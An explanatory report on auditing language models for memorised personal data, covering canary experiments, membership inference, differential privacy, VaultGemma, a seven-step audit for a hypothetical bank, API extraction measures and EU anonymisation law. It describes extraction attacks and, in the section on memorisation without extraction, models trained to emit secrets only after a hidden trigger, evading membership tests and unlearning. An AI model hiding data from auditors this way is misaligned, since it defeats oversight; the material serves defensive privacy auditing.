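Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found that the way a canary presents its secret can matter more than the number of copies. The OpenAI team fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails, some of which were paired with a four-digit code. The code always appeared in the target rewrite. When it also appeared in the rough draft, the model learned to copy it and could fail to recall it when given a draft without it, even after many repetitions. When the draft left the code out during training, the model had to learn which code belonged to which email, and recall could become reliable.

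A company that fine-tunes a model on support conversations could therefore get either result. If customers state their account numbers and the agents repeat them, canaries that appear only in the agents' replies would probably overstate the risk. The finding applies less directly to pre-training, where the model learns to predict the whole text, including the first mention of a number.

Canaries also affect each other. With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, canaries that appeared twice had exposure clearly above chance when the same training run included others repeated up to 64 times. When every canary appeared only twice, exposure fell to chance level. Perhaps the heavily repeated canaries taught the model the format, which made the rarer ones easier to learn. A few copies very late in training could also leave a stronger trace than many early ones.

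A developer testing whether a phone number can safely appear twice in the training data could get a different answer depending on which other canaries were planted. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend repeating an audit with different timings and canary sets before applying its conclusion to other records.

### How many copies it takes

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang measured how extraction changes with repetition. They took 800 email addresses and phone numbers from a dataset made for privacy research and added each to the fine-tuning data 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then tested each model by prefix completion with greedy decoding.

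The extraction rate rose sharply with repetition, but the number of copies needed varied by model. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was 16.4% for targets that appeared 5 times, 64.4% for 10 times and 94.7% for 20 times. Gemma 2 2B already reached 46.9% at 5 copies. Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero up to 10 copies, then rose to 7.7% at 20 and 61.7% at 50.

These groups contained different targets, so some of the increase could have come from easier targets in the high-repetition groups. The team therefore repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 with the same 50 targets at every level. The rate was zero with 1 copy, 36% with 5, 90% with 10 and 98% with 50. The zero rate with 1 copy also suggests that good guesses contributed very little.

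The number of copies needed before the first target could be extracted varied between training runs of the same model, even though only the random seed had changed. A developer therefore can't infer a safe number of copies from one run, let alone from another company's model. All four models in the study had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the team trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole network, so the thresholds for larger models may be quite different.

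### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, a tester who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. Most methods compute a score from the probability the model assigns to the record, since models usually predict text from their training data a little better than other text.

The usual summary of a membership test's performance is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen training record (a member) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

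Many published results were too high because the members and non-members differed in ways other than membership. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A program that only counted words, with no access to the language model, identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. It beat every published attack on that benchmark by recognising newer articles.

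Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the order of the training data. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the text a model has seen partway through is the same sort of text as what comes next. The team took copies of Pythia models saved partway through training and compared the text used before that point with the text used after it. Six published attacks on five models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

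Results for personal data are similar. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on about 24,500 records containing email addresses, in 25 languages, and all eight performed close to chance.

More expensive attacks do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one that works as follows:

1. Train 128 reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of text.
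2. For a given record, collect the scores from the reference models that saw it and from those that didn't.
3. Check which of the two groups the tested model's score resembles more.

For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained with the usual single pass through the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. So the models retain some information about which records they were trained on, but for most records the signal is weak.

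These are the results to rely on for now, but they cover models far smaller than today's leading ones. The clean test needs public training data, the exact order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved during training, which most developers of large models don't release. Almost no one could afford to train 128 reference models the size of today's leading ones, either.

### Why weak membership results don't rule out extraction

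An AUC is an average over all records, and most records appear once and leave little trace. Suppose a model has completely memorised 1% of its training records, which is ten million in a training set of a billion, and learned nothing specific about the rest. A test that always recognised the memorised records would have an AUC of only 0.505 (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5). The standard error in the Pythia experiments was about 0.013, so this result would look like chance.

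A useful measure is the share of members a test catches at a low false-alarm rate. In this example, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch about 2% of members, twice the rate expected by chance.

Noor and colleagues ran a membership test on Gemma 3 1B and got an AUC of 0.514, which is close to chance. Yet after the same training, the model could output 61.7% of the targets that appeared 50 times.

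A membership test can also identify training records that are impractical to extract. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 records their strongest attack rated most likely to be members were in the training data. Even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 queries for a 90% chance of appearing. A membership test can detect that a model assigns a record a slightly higher probability, while extraction requires the model to generate every token correctly.

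Exposure doesn't reliably identify the vulnerable records either. Noor and colleagues measured how well different scores distinguished between planted targets that were extracted and those that weren't, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.69 and the membership test 0.54. Both can help show that training left a trace, but a tester has to try extracting phone numbers to find out which ones a model will output.

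### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the outcome of training. For any outcome, such as the finished model producing Jane Miller's phone number, it requires

Pr(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, with smaller values giving stronger privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure.

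Developers usually achieve this by changing the training process. They calculate how each training example would change the weights, shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size (called clipping), and add random noise to the total. Clipping keeps any single example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides most of its effect.

The protection this gives depends on how easy the secret is to guess. With ε = 2, training on a secret can multiply the model's chance of producing it by at most e^ε, or about 7.4. If a model that never saw a random six-digit number would produce it one time in a million, a model trained on it would do so at most about 7.4 times in a million. But if a model could guess someone's diagnosis 20% of the time without seeing it, the same guarantee allows a model trained on it to be right up to 89% of the time. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026)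 proves that such limits hold however an attacker words the prompts, and that no tighter general limit is possible for many secrets.

### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy throughout *VaultGemma*'s pre-training, with ε at most 2 and δ at most about one in ten billion. Developers more often apply it only during fine-tuning, which does not protect anything the model memorised in pre-training.

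Google's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person, and it treats repeated sequences as separate. Some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times, on top of any copies already on the web. With k copies, the limit loosens from e^ε to about e^(kε). Three copies of the six-digit number raise the maximum probability from 7.4 to about 400 in a million. With seven copies, the calculated maximum exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

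These figures are the maximum the guarantee permits, and the actual risk may be far lower. Still, they are consistent with the earlier finding by Diwan and colleagues that VaultGemma could complete some repeated passages.

The protection makes the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B. Google puts VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an average factual-accuracy score on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. The two models also differ in design and training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

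VaultGemma's privacy guarantee doesn't cover data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without further protection, it reproduced 45.8% of the targets that appeared 50 times.

They also fine-tuned all four models with clipping alone and with full differential privacy at ε = 5. The table shows the smallest number of copies they tested at which a model produced at least half of the targets.

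| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Clipping reduced extraction for some models, but with Gemma 3 it raised extraction at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. With differential privacy, none of 9,600 attempts succeeded, and drawing ten random samples per target didn't change that.

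The differential privacy guarantee can't explain this result at 50 copies, because ε rises to 50 × 5 = 250, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection. The noise may have stopped the models from learning much. On a task with three possible answers, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 63.9% with clipping to 32.4% with differential privacy, about the same as random guessing. Gemma 2 kept 73.8% accuracy on the same task and also leaked nothing, which is better evidence that a model can be both private and useful.

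### Auditing a privacy claim

A mistake in the training code can make a claimed ε false, so auditors test the claim by attacking the model. If ε is 2, a membership test that raises false alarms on 1% of unseen records can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of members. If an auditor's test reliably flags 30% at the same false-alarm rate, the claim is wrong. If it flags only 3%, the claim is still unproven, because a stronger attack might exceed the limit.

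An auditor can also try to extract canaries, but only if they are hard enough to guess. Che and colleagues work out how hard. To keep the chance of extraction below τ when an attacker may make m guesses, a secret with equally likely values must have at least

ε × log₂ e + log₂(m / τ)

bits of randomness. For ε = 2, one guess and a 1% risk, that is about 9.5 bits, or roughly 740 possible values. A random four-digit code is well above this, but a diagnosis or a common surname may not be.

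In a simulation with ε = 1, an attacker with four guesses identified an easily guessed canary 41% of the time, even though the privacy protection was working correctly. Without the model, four guesses would have included the canary 35.5% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 41% figure might have wrongly accused the developer of making a false privacy claim.

### Memorisation without extraction, and extraction without a visible trace

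Che and colleagues mainly argue that memorisation and extraction can diverge completely, so a low score on one is weak evidence about the other. Differential privacy with ε = 2 allows counterfactual memorisation, the measure from the previous section, to be as high as 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it limits the chance of extracting a random six-digit number to a few in a million.

They built a case of each kind. In one, a model learns a secret along with equally probable decoys. For instance, two plausible tokens at each of eight steps give 256 possible endings, only one of which is the secret. When they trained Pythia 410M on data with 256 such endings, a test based on the model's probabilities separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly. But an attacker with 16 guesses recovered only one secret out of 16, as expected from guessing endings at random.

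In the other case, the model produces the secret after an unrelated trigger phrase but not after the text that belongs before it. The team fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 1.5B to do this. The models produced the secret at least 98% of the time after the trigger and never after the text that belongs before it. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of five common membership tests detected only 8% to 23% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. It detected nearly all secrets of 16 tokens, because the model had also learned how the parts of a long secret follow one another.

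The team then applied unlearning until a standard check no longer detected the secret. The trigger still produced it in 81% to 100% of attempts, because the check tested for the secret only after its usual opening.

Decoys this evenly balanced may never arise in ordinary training, and only someone who controls the training run can plant the hidden trigger. An auditor who trusts the developer can therefore give both problems less weight than one who suspects the developer of wanting to pass a test. But Che and colleagues count the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, which extracted strings that prefix completion mostly missed, as a real example of the trigger problem. A test of the model's probabilities might still have detected those strings.

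## How to test whether a model lacks the data or only withholds it

None of the tests described so far can, by itself, distinguish a chat model that never stored a phone number from one that stored it and declines to give it. A combination can often do so. The tester runs some tests that refusals affect and some that they don't, on records that were in the training data and on comparable records that weren't. The procedure has seven steps:

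1. State who might seek the data, what access they would have and how many queries they could send.
2. Collect records known to be in the training data, matching records known not to be, and canaries if the developer can still plant them.
3. Test the chat model as deployed, with its filters and standing instructions in place.
4. Test its base model, or calculate the probabilities that the chat model assigns to the true records.
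5. Retrain a copy and test it again, next to an unexposed control that gets the same retraining.
6. Count refusals, wrong answers and correct answers separately.
7. Report the sensitivity of each test, its false-positive rate, the number of queries and the statistical uncertainty.

The examples below follow an imaginary bank that has fine-tuned a chat model on old messages from its customers. The bank wants to know whether the model has stored the customers' phone numbers.

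### Choosing the attacker and the records

If only the bank's staff can use the model, and only through a chat window, the test of the deployed model covers most of the risk. If the bank publishes the weights, anyone can repeat the base-model and retraining tests, so those results matter more.

The test should use many queries, because they are cheap and running more of them can expose data that the model outputs less often. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT for about $200.

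Each training record should clearly belong to one person. Luo and colleagues kept only passages with exactly one detected name, to avoid assigning a phone number to the wrong person. The unseen records should have the same format and similar surrounding text as the training records. Noor and colleagues drew their 800 planted values and 1,000 unseen ones from the same dataset, then checked that the two groups didn't differ significantly in length or in the mix of email addresses and phone numbers.

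The bank can do better by choosing 1,000 customers at random before training and leaving out their messages. Apart from chance differences, random choice makes the groups comparable even in ways nobody thought to check. The bank also has to look for other copies of the same numbers. When Wei and colleagues built the *Hubble* models, they removed 7,540 training documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. These were less than 0.002% of all documents, but leaving them in would have made the copy counts wrong.

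Planting test records does little harm to a model. The inserted texts in *Hubble* made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, and models trained with them did as well on general tasks as models trained without them. The bank should plant phone numbers rather than another kind of secret, because Wei and colleagues found that models memorised occupations, email addresses and random ID codes to different degrees, even within the same biography.

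Once a model is trained, the tester can no longer plant canaries but can use text that someone has already extracted from it by another method, as Nasr and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

The bank should also choose the final version of the model before measuring any leakage. Noor and colleagues chose their training settings and final versions by performance on ordinary tasks. A developer who looks at the privacy results first could train ten versions and report on the one that happened to leak least.

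### Running the three kinds of test

The tester should use the same records in every test, so that a difference in scores can't come from a difference in records.

To test the deployed chat model, the tester asks for each customer's number in several wordings, with random sampling, up to the query budget. If the service can search the web or open customer files, the tester needs to run the test once with those tools on, to measure what users can obtain, and once with them off, to measure what comes from the weights.

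The direction of the question matters too. Wei and colleagues added invented chat logs to the training data, pairing each username with a persona, a short description of the person's life and interests. The models did little better than chance at picking the right persona for a username from ten options. When they had to pick the right username for a persona, again from ten, the best model was right 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times. A set of test questions that gives only names and requests the matching numbers could therefore miss a link that appears when the model is given a number and asked for the name.

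The bank should run the base-model test on its own fine-tuned model. The original base model was not trained on the customers' messages, which were added during fine-tuning, so a low score on it would be meaningless. The bank should compare the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to each true number with the probabilities it assigns to made-up numbers and to the numbers of customers left out of fine-tuning.

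The bank can still use the original model to build an unexposed control. It can fine-tune the original on the same messages without those of the target customers, then apply the same retraining to the control and the exposed model. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on a small scale, and retraining helped only the model that had seen the targets. Most companies that can fine-tune once can afford to do it twice, but they can rarely afford to repeat the pre-training.

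### Counting refusals and wrong answers

Some recent benchmarks report refusals or omissions as well as leaks. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives separate leak and refusal rates for personal details supplied in the prompt, although it treats a higher refusal rate as better privacy. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which tests AI agents that handle private information, reports leaks and omissions separately because counting only leaks can reward a model for withholding too much. The best-scoring model depended on the measure, with GPT-5.5 having the lowest leak rate (14.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 the lowest omission rate (10.8%).

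Both benchmarks measure leakage from context. A test for memorised data also needs a category for wrong answers, because a wrong answer shows that the model attempted the question.

If two chat models are each asked for 1,000 customers' numbers and neither gives a correct one, both have a leak rate of zero. But one may have refused 20 requests and given 980 wrong numbers, while the other refused 990 and gave 10 wrong numbers. Even if those ten customers were typical of the rest, zero correct answers out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. For the model that answered 980 times, the limit is 0.3%. If a model refuses more readily when it has the number, its answers are a biased sample and the 26% limit is too low.

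### Correcting a low score for what the test misses

Suppose the bank asks its chat model for the numbers of 1,000 customers and finds none. If the test would detect a share d of all customers' numbers, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is (1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when d is about 0.3%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the test would detect no more than about 0.3% of its customers' numbers.

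That is a limit on what the test detects, and a test can miss most of what a model has memorised. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

share detected = share memorised × sensitivity

so the limit on the share memorised is the limit on the share detected, divided by the sensitivity. Prefix completion found only 3.5% of the strings that the 2023 version of ChatGPT was known to have memorised. If the bank's test were equally insensitive, the limit would be

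0.3% ÷ 3.5% ≈ 8.6%

The model could have memorised the phone numbers of about 86 of the 1,000 customers, and the test could still have found none.

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on share memorised, after zero hits in 1,000 | Records needed, with zero hits, for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 75% | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 20% | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3.5% | 8.6% | 86,000 |

A more sensitive test is therefore often a better investment than a larger sample.

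The correction rests on the strong assumption that the test is as likely to detect the bank's records, if memorised, as the records used to measure its sensitivity. The ChatGPT strings were unusually long and had all come out in response to one kind of prompt. If the test were half as likely to detect phone numbers, the limit would double to about 17%. Canaries can also mislead, because a test may easily find a canary with 50 copies and still miss a customer's phone number that appeared twice. The bank should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each number of copies.

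A chat test's sensitivity is the share of memorised records it finds, so it has to be measured only on records that the model has memorised. Say a bank plants 1,000 numbers in the training data, and a probability test shows that the model has memorised 400 of them. If the chat test finds 20 of those 400, its sensitivity is 5%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 2%, by counting numbers the model never memorised as failures of the test. Even 5% may be too high, since the calculation leaves out memorised numbers that both tests miss.

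The 3.5% sensitivity figure came from 1,000 strings, so the true value could be as low as about 2.5%. If we allow for chance in both measurements, a cautious 95% limit for the bank would be 15% instead of 8.6%.

Repeated tests on the same records add less certainty than they seem to. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 unsuccessful extraction attempts under differential privacy, using the same 800 values on four models with three training runs each. Treating the attempts as independent records would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the extraction rate, but with only 800 distinct values the limit is closer to 0.4%.

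If the test does find some correct numbers, the tester also has to subtract lucky guesses. With h as the hit rate for training records, f the hit rate for unseen records and s the sensitivity, the estimate is

share memorised = (h − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the bank's test gets 30 of 1,000 training numbers right and 10 of 1,000 unseen ones, and has a sensitivity of 40%, the estimate is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.4 − 0.01), or about 5%. The raw hit rate of 3% would be too low, even though it includes the guesses. The formula can't correct for a badly matched set of unseen records, such as one whose prompts contain fewer cues.

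### What each pattern of results shows

In this table, "high" means clearly above the score for unseen records, and "low" means not clearly above it.

| Chat model as deployed | Base model or record probabilities | Retrained copy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, mostly refusals | Not tested | Not tested | The model seldom discloses the data in response to these prompts. It may or may not hold the data. |
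| Low | High in the base model | Not tested | The base model holds the data. The chat model probably still holds much of it, but later training may have removed some. |
| Low | High probabilities in the chat model | Any result | The chat model holds the data, and the test of its replies didn't bring it out. If most replies were refusals, the model is withholding it. |
| Low | Low | High, with no gain in the control | The chat model holds the data, and the other tests missed it. |
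| Low | Low | More correct answers, with an equal gain in the control | Retraining improved the model's guesses. This is no evidence that it holds the data. |
| High | Low in the base model | Any result | The model may have learned the data after pre-training, or the service may be looking it up. |
| Many correct answers, but no more than for unseen records | Same | Same | The model guesses well. Users can obtain correct details, but training on these records isn't the reason. |
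| Low | Low | Low, and the tests find few known memorised records | The tests are too weak to support a conclusion. |
| Low | Low | Low, and the tests find most known memorised records | The model holds little or none of this data, up to the calculated limit. |

Only the result in the last row supports a claim that the data is missing, and it takes the most work to obtain. A claim that the model holds the data is much easier to support, because one well-controlled positive result is enough.

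The last row also depends on trusting the developer, because someone who controls the training could make a model hide particular records from every test an auditor is likely to run. Bakman and colleagues and Che and colleagues showed this by building such models.

### Measuring extraction risk through an API

Outside testers usually reach a commercial model through its API, the interface other programs use to send prompts and receive replies. Their measurements depend on what the API returns. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, OpenAI's API for GPT-5 returned no token probabilities and gave no control over decoding. Anthropic's API for Claude also returned no probabilities but allowed some control over decoding. The APIs for GPT-4 and Gemini returned probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens.

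One proposed test measures how many queries the best possible attacker would need to extract protected text. A model is (l, b)-inextractable if extracting any protected sequence of l tokens takes at least 2ᵇ queries on average. To estimate b, the tester feeds the model the true text and records how highly the model ranks each true token among its predictions. An attacker who can choose the decoding settings could restrict the model to its r most probable tokens and make them almost equally likely, which gives a token of rank r a chance of about 1/r. Multiplying these chances gives the best possible success rate for one query.

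If the five tokens of a phone number have ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the best chance of extracting it is 1 × 1 × ½ × 1 × ¼, or one in eight. The attacker therefore needs about eight queries, and b is 3. If the model's actual probabilities for those tokens are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.05, ordinary random sampling would produce the number about once in 91 attempts. The measure that Hayes and colleagues proposed would be about 91, because it assumes fixed decoding settings.

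Fixed settings can also miss records entirely. Liu and colleagues found that top-40 sampling on Llama 3.1 8B could extract at most about 1.5% of 50-token sequences from a sample of web text, even with 100,000 queries, a limit their own measure does not have.

However, no real attacker could choose the best settings for each token, because that requires knowing the rank of the right token in advance. The estimate is also less general than its definition, because it optimises the decoding but uses only one kind of prompt, the text that comes before the record in the training data. In one experiment on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on emails, the team used hundreds of times more queries to optimise a prompt and barely improved on the original 50 tokens. But the choice of prompt can matter a great deal with a chat model that refuses, so a high value of b doesn't rule out extraction by other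 prompts.

| Measure | What the tester needs | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sampling (Nasr and colleagues) | Text replies and a large collection to search | Memorised passages the model outputs without specific prompts | Misses text that needs a particular prompt |
| Exact-record probability (Hayes and colleagues) | The probability of each true token | Queries needed with fixed decoding settings | Can score a record as impossible because of one unlikely token |
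| Near-copy search (Cooper and colleagues) | The most probable tokens at every step | A minimum chance of producing a close copy | Can drop a likely copy partway through |
| Best-attacker queries (Liu and colleagues) | The rank of each true token | Queries needed with the best decoding settings | Assumes knowledge that attackers don't have |

If a service returns only text, a tester can use only free sampling, prefix completion and repeated requests. The near-copy search would need adapting, because its main version uses the top 40 tokens and none of the listed services returned more than 20. Liu and colleagues tested open models, using only the probabilities that an API would return.

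All of these measures still require a comparison with records that were not in the training data, because Liu and colleagues found that some text outside the training data was also easy to extract.

A low score through an API doesn't show whether the model lacks the data or withholds it. For a set of book passages, extra training reduced the share that was extractable with about four billion queries (b = 32) from 20% in the original Llama model to 0.4% in a chat version. That greatly reduces the risk of extraction by anyone who has only API access. But the earlier retraining experiments suggest that some of the passages are probably still in the weights.

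### What European law asks of a model claimed to be anonymous

A developer has a strong reason to claim that a model is anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* explains that if running a model involves no personal data, EU data protection law doesn't apply to running it, even if the developer unlawfully trained it on personal data.

The opinion leaves each case to the national authorities, but it requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data, directly from the model or through queries, to be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning each person whose data the developer used. It gives no number for "insignificant".

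A chat test measures only how likely someone is to obtain data through queries. The opinion also requires authorities to consider direct access to the model, and notes that measures affecting outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. If a bank publishes its model's weights, a perfect refusal rate is therefore weak support for a claim of anonymity, and the bank would also need the probability and retraining tests. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use, because outsiders have fewer realistic ways to reach it.

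Average rates are poorly suited to a standard that protects each person. If the bank has a million customers, a limit of 0.3% still allows for 3,000 people with memorised numbers, and a limit of 8.6% allows for 86,000. A random sample can disprove a claim of anonymity much more easily than it can establish one, so the bank should also test the customers most at risk, such as those whose numbers appear in the most messages.

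The opinion cautions that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. It also calls for documentation of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and what the results were. If an authority can't confirm from this documentation that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance.

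The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 would change part of this assessment. The 2024 opinion refers authorities to criteria from 2014, which the new guidelines are meant to replace once final, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ends on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

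The draft makes anonymity depend on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. The same model could count as anonymous for a company that can only prompt it, but as personal data for a company that has the weights. This distinction wouldn't help a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone could then use the stronger methods.

The draft tests for guessing with something close to an unexposed control. When someone uses a model to infer a fact about a person, the draft asks whether the inference depends on that person's records. One way to check is to compare the result with that of a version made without those records. If both versions give the same email address, the inference comes from general patterns and doesn't count against the model. This is a legal version of the test for counterfactual memorisation, although the draft doesn't use the term. If the comparison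 isn't possible, the draft accepts other evidence.

A successful attack on one person can defeat a claim of anonymity, but only if the attacker can be reasonably confident in the answer. In one of the draft's examples, a method infers the salaries of an organisation's employees but gets only one right, and nobody can tell which, so the draft doesn't count this as identification. The tester should therefore record both whether a correct answer appeared and whether an attacker could recognise it. An attacker can easily check a phone number by calling it, and may also be confident enough to act on a diagnosis that the model gives in 90 of 100 replies.

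The draft cautions against relying on "lack of motivation", since motives change and people also identify others by accident. It says AI agents are likely to make attacks cheaper, and recommends reassessing the risk periodically. Developers should therefore date their test reports and repeat the tests when new extraction methods appear.

### Cost, access and worst cases

The full procedure takes a lot of work, but a tester rarely needs all of it. Calculating the probability of a record takes one pass through the model, so scoring 1,000 training records and 1,000 unseen ones takes about as much compute as processing 2,000 short prompts. If the training records score clearly higher, the tester has shown that the model retains information about them and can stop, unless the aim is to measure how much an attacker could extract. Only a developer who wants to claim that the data is absent needs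 to run the full procedure.

Testers can also try their methods on the public *Hubble* models to see whether a new test works at all. The results wouldn't show how sensitive the test is on a commercial model, because the *Hubble* models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.

Testing with real people's data creates a privacy risk, because the tester needs a file of names and correct phone numbers. Sending that file to an outside service would disclose the data the test is meant to protect. Canaries, which are invented records planted in the training data, avoid this risk and are the better choice wherever the developer can plant them. For real records, the developer can run the tests on its own systems, have a program compare each reply with the true value, and store the counts instead of the replies. People would still need to check a small sample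 of replies, under the same access rules as for the original records.

A test may also uncover a way to extract data from a service that people are using. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about their method in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing it.

If a model mostly refuses, outsiders without the base model, token probabilities or permission to retrain a copy can reach only the first row of the table of results. The developer has this access and, under the 2024 opinion, is responsible for demonstrating anonymity. If it won't share the model, it could run the tests under supervision, on records that the auditor selects after the developer has fixed the final version. An auditor who can't arrange this should report that the question remains open, rather than treat the lack of a positive result as a pass.

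Tests like these often exaggerate everyday risk, since few people who use a bank's chatbot have the training text or will retrain a copy of the model. Liu and colleagues argue that the worst case is still worth measuring because a single extraction can do irreversible harm. This is a good argument when the data is a diagnosis or the address of someone in hiding, but a weaker one when it is an office phone number already on the web.

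A bank can report how often ordinary requests produce a customer's number and how many numbers someone with the weights could recover. The first figure helps it decide whether the chatbot is safe to offer to customers, and the second whether the weights are safe to publish. European law covers an attacker who can download a published model and retrain it at a reasonable cost, but it doesn't require protection against one with knowledge that no real attacker could have.
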